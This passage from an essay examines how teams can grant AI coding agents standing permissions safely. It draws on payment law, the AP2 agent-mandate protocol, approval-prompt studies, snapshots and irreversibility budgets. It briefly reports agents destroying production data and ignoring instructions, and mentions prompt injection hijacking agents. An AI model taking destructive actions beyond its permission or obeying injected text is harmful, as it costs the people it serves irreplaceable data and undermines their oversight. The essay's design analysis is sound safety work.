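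It's less clear how much showing prompts less often raises *d*. The testers' 17% early in a session is far better than 5%, but even then they presumably had habits from years of dismissing dialog boxes. A prompt that appears twice a week and looks different from the others might do much better, but none of these studies tested one.

Hospitals have tried something similar with software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings when the system graded alerts by severity, and 34% when it didn't. That is encouraging, although a rate of exactly 100% suggests that the graded system may have made those warnings hard to override.

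In another setting, severity alone was not enough to make people heed warnings. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers initially accepted only 11.8% of alerts about very severe interactions. Most of the overrides were justified, because the alerts were usually wrong. For example, one common alert concerned two anticoagulants that the patient was never due to take at the same time.

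The same could easily happen with an agent's questions. If one deletion in a thousand is unwanted, the runner will on average answer "yes" 999 times for every time she should refuse, however serious the subject. In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, between 39% and 50% of the requests were bad, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. The *d* from these experiments is probably too high for ordinary work.

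An agent can do better by asking only when something looks wrong. Suppose it checks the facts before each deletion and asks about the one in 50 that looks odd, and suppose these include 80% of the unwanted deletions. The chance that a deletion it asks about is unwanted rises from 0.1% to 4%. Even with the average tester's *d* of 0.136, each question is then worth 0.04 × 0.136 × $50,000 = $272. The runner also has more reason to read the questions if the right answer is "no" one time in 25. The 80% is an assumption, and asking this way fails whenever the agent's checks miss the problem.

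Experienced users rely less on approving actions beforehand and more on watching and interrupting. Anthropic found that they let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5%. This is a sensible way to supervise edits that people can undo, but it is little help when a deletion takes nine seconds.

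Even a careful runner may rely too much on how the agent frames the question. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Each choice had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, but the analysts' expertise gave them little independence from it.

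If the PocketOS agent had stopped to ask, it would probably have asked whether to delete a staging volume, and a sensible person could have agreed at once. To protect that person, the prompt would have needed to include facts from a source other than the agent, such as the monitor Hossain and colleagues used, which records what the agent actually did.

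## Conditions and limits that can make an advance authorization hold

Banks have handled standing authorization for decades. Many people let a landlord or a power company take money from their accounts every month, and few want to confirm each payment. The arrangement depends on rules about what customers sign, and even more on what they can do when a payment is wrong.

### How the law treats a recurring payment

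In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Under the regulation, a transfer is preauthorized if the customer approves it in advance and it recurs at fairly regular intervals. The underlying statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Preauthorized transfers*, allows customers to authorize such transfers "only in writing" and requires that they receive a copy. An electronic signature is enough. But if a customer agrees only orally, the company can't sign a form on her behalf, according to Wolters Kluwer's compliance manual *Preauthorized Withdrawals*.

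Under federal regulations published in the eCFR, when the amount of an automatic payment changes, the company or the bank must send the customer written notice of the new amount and the date at least 10 days ahead. If the bill always varies, the customer can choose to be notified only when the amount falls outside an agreed range, which must be one the customer could anticipate. For a gas bill, that range might run from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter one.

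She can also stop a payment. According to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the bank must honour an oral order if she gives it at least three business days before the debit. If the bank requires written confirmation and she doesn't send it, the order lapses after 14 days. Starting the payments takes her signature, but she can stop the next one by phone. An instruction file could also make permission easier to withdraw than to give, since a mistaken withdrawal usually does much less harm than a mistaken permission.

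The euro area's counterpart, the SEPA Direct Debit scheme, relies more on refunds. Under its core scheme, a customer can get a refund from her bank within eight weeks without giving a reason, and within 13 months if she never authorized the debit. The company must normally notify her 14 days before each collection. A mandate also lapses if the company doesn't use it for 36 months, but this doesn't affect a gym that collects every month.

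These refund rights weaken the comparison with instruction files. A customer can safely authorize a direct debit without knowing next February's bill because she can undo a wrong payment. The engineer who wrote "clean up old data" gave a similar permission for an act that may be impossible to undo. Regulation E protects only consumers, so a company whose agent pays from a business account can't rely on it.

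### A mandate for an absent shopper

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies a similar idea to AI agents that shop. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the Alliance's announcement to 28 April 2026. The current version, 0.2, added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away, as the FIDO Alliance explains. They work like this:

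1. The user describes what she wants, and the agent repeats back what it thinks she expects it to buy.
2. The agent drafts two documents, called open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable shops and items, and the payment mandate limits the money.
3. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, shows her both mandates. She approves them with a fingerprint or something similar, and the program signs them cryptographically so that any later change is detectable. Each mandate names the agent's own key, which prevents another agent from using it.
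4. She leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting order.
5. The agent signs two closed mandates, which cover that exact order and refer back to the open ones.
6. The company that holds her payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token.
7. The merchant checks the checkout mandates, takes the payment and returns a signed receipt.

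A payment mandate can limit the payee, the payment method, the size of each payment, the total budget, the number of uses and the dates. In AP2's sample, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of women's size 9 gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200, and the agent pays $199. The sample mandates expire one hour after signing.

A mandate's expiry time is optional, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task. That period could still be weeks for one of AP2's examples, "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". AP2 therefore also recommends that users be able to manage their active mandates, and that the agent notify them even when it acts alone.

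The merchant first verifies the chain of signatures. It then checks that the closed mandate matches the order it signed, and that the order meets every limit in the open checkout mandate. These checks must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. If the merchant's software doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat the limit as failed, and it can then bring the user back to approve the final order. By contrast, an agent that reads an unfamiliar condition in CLAUDE.md may guess what it means.

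AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an agent, so they treat the agent as a potential attacker. The limits cap what a hijacked agent can spend, but it could still choose the worst shoes that meet the conditions, at the highest price allowed.

Formal limits can also be unclear. AP2's documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50, presumably meaning dollars. In another AP2 example, a user wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A program can easily check the price, but the agent has to turn "close" into a choice of particular tickets before the user signs, and the merchant can check only that choice.

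AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after the user approves. The merchant then has to trust that the provider obtained her approval.

If she later disputes a purchase, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what she authorized and what the agent bought. AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve the dispute, so any refund depends on the card's or bank's rules. Much of the system is unfinished. AP2's sample code uses mock payment providers, and the FIDO Alliance is still developing its standards from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has released a separate draft framework for comment. The framework would let the companies that handle a card payment see what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

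### What a plain text file lacks

The March line has none of the main protections in these payment systems.

Git's change history doesn't establish who edited the file unless the change is cryptographically signed, and even a signature doesn't prove that the person had authority over the data.

The agent also can't tell from the file whether someone has tampered with it. Anyone who can edit the repository, often including the agent itself, can add a permission. Under AP2, the agent can draft a mandate but must not have access to the key that signs it. A team can get some of the same protection by requiring a named person to approve every change to the instruction file.

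The limits in an instruction file are not enforced unless the team builds something to enforce them. Without that, a limit of five deletions a day depends on the model keeping count.

Finally, there is no refund, but Hua and colleagues built the checker for agents' actions described earlier as part of an insurance scheme that would provide one. An agent's provider deposits money and makes specific promises, for example that the agent will email only people on a given list. The harness signs a record after each action, so the user can detect later changes to it. The user receives a fixed payout if she proves a violation or if the provider doesn't produce the records within three days.

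Hua and colleagues tested the system with 16 claims on a live blockchain. In their benchmark tests, the checker wrongly reported violations at a rate of about 7%. A fixed payout could be far smaller than the loss. The scheme can also enforce only rules that a program can check, such as "never send money to account 183509" but not "never send money to people I don't like." "Clean up old data" would have the same problem.

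### The parts of a careful authorization

The payment systems suggest eight parts that a careful standing authorization needs. The March line has about two of them.

| Part | Counterpart in payments | What the March line has |
|---|---|---|
| Named operation | A debit or a purchase | "Force-push" and "deploy", but only "clean up" for deletion |
| Exact target | The payee and the items | Nothing |
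| Preconditions the agent can check | A price below $100 | "When tests pass" |
| Cap | A maximum payment, a total budget, a number of uses | Nothing |
| Expiry date | The end of the mandate | Nothing |
| Record | A signed receipt | Nothing |
| Notice period | 10 days' written notice of a changed amount | "Do not ask" |
| Way to withdraw | A stop-payment order | Nothing, though someone can delete the line |

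The operation and target determine the authorization's scope, and an expiry date gives someone a reason to check whether the facts have changed. The cap, the record and the notice serve different purposes.

A cap limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If an agent misunderstands what counts as a "preview database" and may delete five a day, it can destroy five before the next morning, whereas without a cap it could destroy all of them in a minute. Payments usually need a cap on each payment as well as on the total, because a $1,000 monthly budget still permits a single mistaken payment of $1,000.

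A record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says fraud teams and regulators need to know what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether it stayed within those bounds. A team needs the same facts about a deletion, plus what the agent checked and how to reverse it.

Notice may be the most useful condition to borrow. A confirmation reaches only the person running the agent, but a message in the team's channel also reaches the people whose data is at stake, who can object. Suppose five people read the notice independently, and each has a 13.6% chance of spotting a mistake, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous command. The chance that at least one of them spots it is 1 - 0.864^5, or about 52%. Real teams will do worse if everyone assumes somebody else is reading.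 Silence after a notice also doesn't amount to consent, since people may just be busy.

An advance authorization should be easy to withdraw without having to find the person who wrote it. Zhang and Xu make revocability part of their definition of a right to delegate. A team can reasonably let anyone suspend a permission but allow only the responsible person to restore it.

### Changing the act

Backups, delays and dry runs make an action less harmful when the permission turns out to be wrong. Most of these safeguards are old and well tested.

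Backups and snapshots are standard practice, and a separate copy would have reduced several of the losses described earlier. An agent can also easily meet a precondition such as "take a snapshot first", provided the snapshot is stored where the deletion can't reach it.

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Git has one for pushes, and Terraform can save a plan of the resources it would destroy and later carry out exactly that plan. Terraform also enforces a precondition by rejecting the saved plan as stale if its record of the infrastructure has changed in the meantime. Many database commands have no dry run, so the agent itself has to list the records a command would affect.

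Delayed deletion hides the data first and destroys it later. Many storage services offer this, and Railway introduced a 48-hour window after the PocketOS loss. Whether 48 hours is enough depends on how quickly people notice. Suppose the time until someone misses the data is random, with an average of *m* days. The chance that they notice within *w* days is:

1 - e^(-*w*/*m*)

If people take three days on average to notice that a live database is gone, a 48-hour recovery window catches about 49% of mistakes and a week catches 90%. PocketOS's customers noticed much faster. But for records that people look at about twice a year (*m* = 180), even 30 days catches only 15%. This is a problem for an instruction like "clean up old data", because old data is mostly data that nobody has opened lately. The agent should therefore keep old data recoverable for longer after deletion than frequently used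 data, or move it to cheap storage instead of deleting it.

A harness could also save the old state automatically before each destructive step. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) calls this reversible execution and includes it in an open-source system. The system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks in the published test, but the test didn't measure how often it could restore what an agent had destroyed.

An **irreversibility budget** limits the total effect of many small acts that each seem harmless. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes one for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1, and the agent adds up its scores. When the total reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. In the paper's worked scenario, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each but share a group budget of 25, so the group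 would have to pause well before every drone had used its own budget.

Nobody appears to have tested this outside that scenario, and the rule has two gaps if a software team copies it directly. First, the agent pauses only after the action that exhausts the budget. An agent that has used 4.9 of its 5 points could still take a 1-point action and finish at 5.9, so it should add each action's score before taking the action. Second, the maximum score is 1, so an agent could destroy four production databases and still have one point left. An irreversibility budget, like a payment budget, needs a separate limit on each action. Someone also has to choose the scores, and a command can't have a single fixed score because its reversibility depends on where it runs.

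### The March line, rewritten

Suppose the engineer leads the project and has authority over everything she mentions. Her careful version might read:

> The project lead renewed these agent permissions on 1 September 2026. They end on 30 November 2026.
>
> 1. Force-push: After a rebase, you may use `git push --force-with-lease` up to 10 times a day on branches starting with `agent/`, but only if you made every commit you would replace.
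>
> 2. Delete preview databases: You may delete up to 5 databases a day from the `previews` account. Each must be more than 30 days old, its pull request must be closed, and nothing may have connected to it for 7 days. Post its name in the team channel two working days ahead, and wait if anyone objects. Take a snapshot just before deleting and keep it for 30 days.
>
> 3. Deploy: You may deploy the main branch to production at most once a day, from Monday to Thursday between 9:00 and 15:00, if the full test suite passes and the release doesn't change the database's structure.
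>
> Log each act in `agent-log.md`, with the permission you used, what you checked and how to undo it. If a condition fails, if you can't check it, or if you find something I probably didn't expect, ask. Anyone can suspend these permissions by adding a file called `AGENT-STOP` to the main branch. Fetch that branch and look for the file before each act.

This is much longer than the original 13 words, and the engineer had to decide what "old data" meant to write it. She also had to give up letting the agent delete old records from any other database, because she couldn't state a condition she would trust for those deletions.

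The colleague opens a session on Monday 9 November and asks the agent to free some space. Three of the preview databases look old.

The permission rightly covers the database `preview-412`, which is 41 days old. Its pull request has closed, and nothing has connected to it for two weeks. The agent posts the database's name on Monday and nobody objects. On Wednesday it repeats the checks, takes a snapshot, deletes the database and logs what it did. The colleague never has to answer a question, which was the point of the permission.

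The permission rightly stops the agent at `preview-398`. The database is 60 days old and its pull request has closed, but something connected to it that morning. The agent asks and learns that the sales team has been using it for demonstrations. Under the March line, an agent could easily have counted the database as old data.

The permission gives the wrong result for `preview-405`. In September, a support engineer investigating a customer's complaint copied the records of a failed payment into that database. The original logs no longer exist, and she is now on leave until January. The database passes every check. She doesn't see the notice, and nobody else recognizes the name. The agent deletes the database on Wednesday 11 November, and the snapshot expires on 11 December, a few weeks before she returns.

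The agent did nothing wrong, because the deletion was within the scope of the permission and the agent had no sign that the project lead would object. A valid permission can still lead to a loss. The team could keep snapshots for 90 days or let people mark a database as needed. Either change would have saved the records, though other unusual cases would presumably still cause losses.

### Limits the model can't ignore

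Everything in the rewritten version is still text, so it works only if the model follows it. Agents have ignored plainer instructions than these.

The daily cap can fail when two people run agents at once. A new session doesn't remember the previous one, so each agent has to count the day's deletions from the log. Both may count four, and each may then make what it takes to be the fifth. To prevent a similar problem, AP2 forbids an agent that has presented a mandate from presenting it for another order until it receives a signed rejection, and payment companies may reject overlapping requests.

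The best fix for deletion is probably a small program, `delete-preview`, that checks the age, the pull request, the connections, the notice and the day's count, takes the snapshot, and only then deletes the database. The agent's credentials would let it run this command but not delete databases directly. The permission in CLAUDE.md would shrink to "You may run `delete-preview` without asking", and a model that misremembered the conditions would do no harm. The program has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Some judgment would still be left to the model, such as noticing "something I probably didn't expect", because no program can check for that.

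*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that puts similar controls outside the agent's text files. On this platform for scientific computing, each job an agent submits carries the identity of the user the agent works for, and the agent has only that user's privileges. The case studies show these controls working as designed but don't measure how much harm the controls prevent.

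### Which actions suit these terms

Conditions and limits work best for force pushes. The agent can check the branch's name and who wrote its commits, and the hosting service can block force pushes to all other branches. If the service also keeps overwritten commits, a mistake takes about an hour to fix.

Card payments are also well suited to advance authorization. A company can give the agent a card that has a low limit and works only at certain merchants, and the bank will enforce both restrictions whatever the model does. AP2 also supports cryptocurrency, but those transfers are final, so the cap has to be an amount the payer can afford to lose.

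Whether an advance authorization to delete data can hold depends on the data. Preview databases have names, ages and owners, so a program can check them against the authorization's conditions. Customer records are harder, because their value often depends on a dispute or legal duty that isn't visible in the database. Keeping a long-lived snapshot can also cause problems if the law required the company to delete the records.

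Conditions and limits can only partly cover deployments. It is easy to check that tests have passed, that the release falls within permitted hours, and that it makes no structural changes to the database. The team can also release a new version to 1% of users first, which limits how many people a fault reaches before someone rolls it back. But a rollback can't undo what the fault has already done to those users.

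These terms work least well for messages to outsiders. An author can list the permitted recipients, cap the number of messages sent each day and hold each one for ten minutes before it leaves, but none of these limits controls the content. Hua and colleagues' rule for email checks whether the recipient is on a list, and an approved recipient can still receive a promise the company can't keep or a file meant for somebody else. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a message that has already been delivered.

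A standing permission can work for messages whose wording is fixed in advance, such as "Your order has shipped", if a program fills in the details from the order. For messages the agent composes itself, it makes more sense to let it write drafts without asking and have a person send them.
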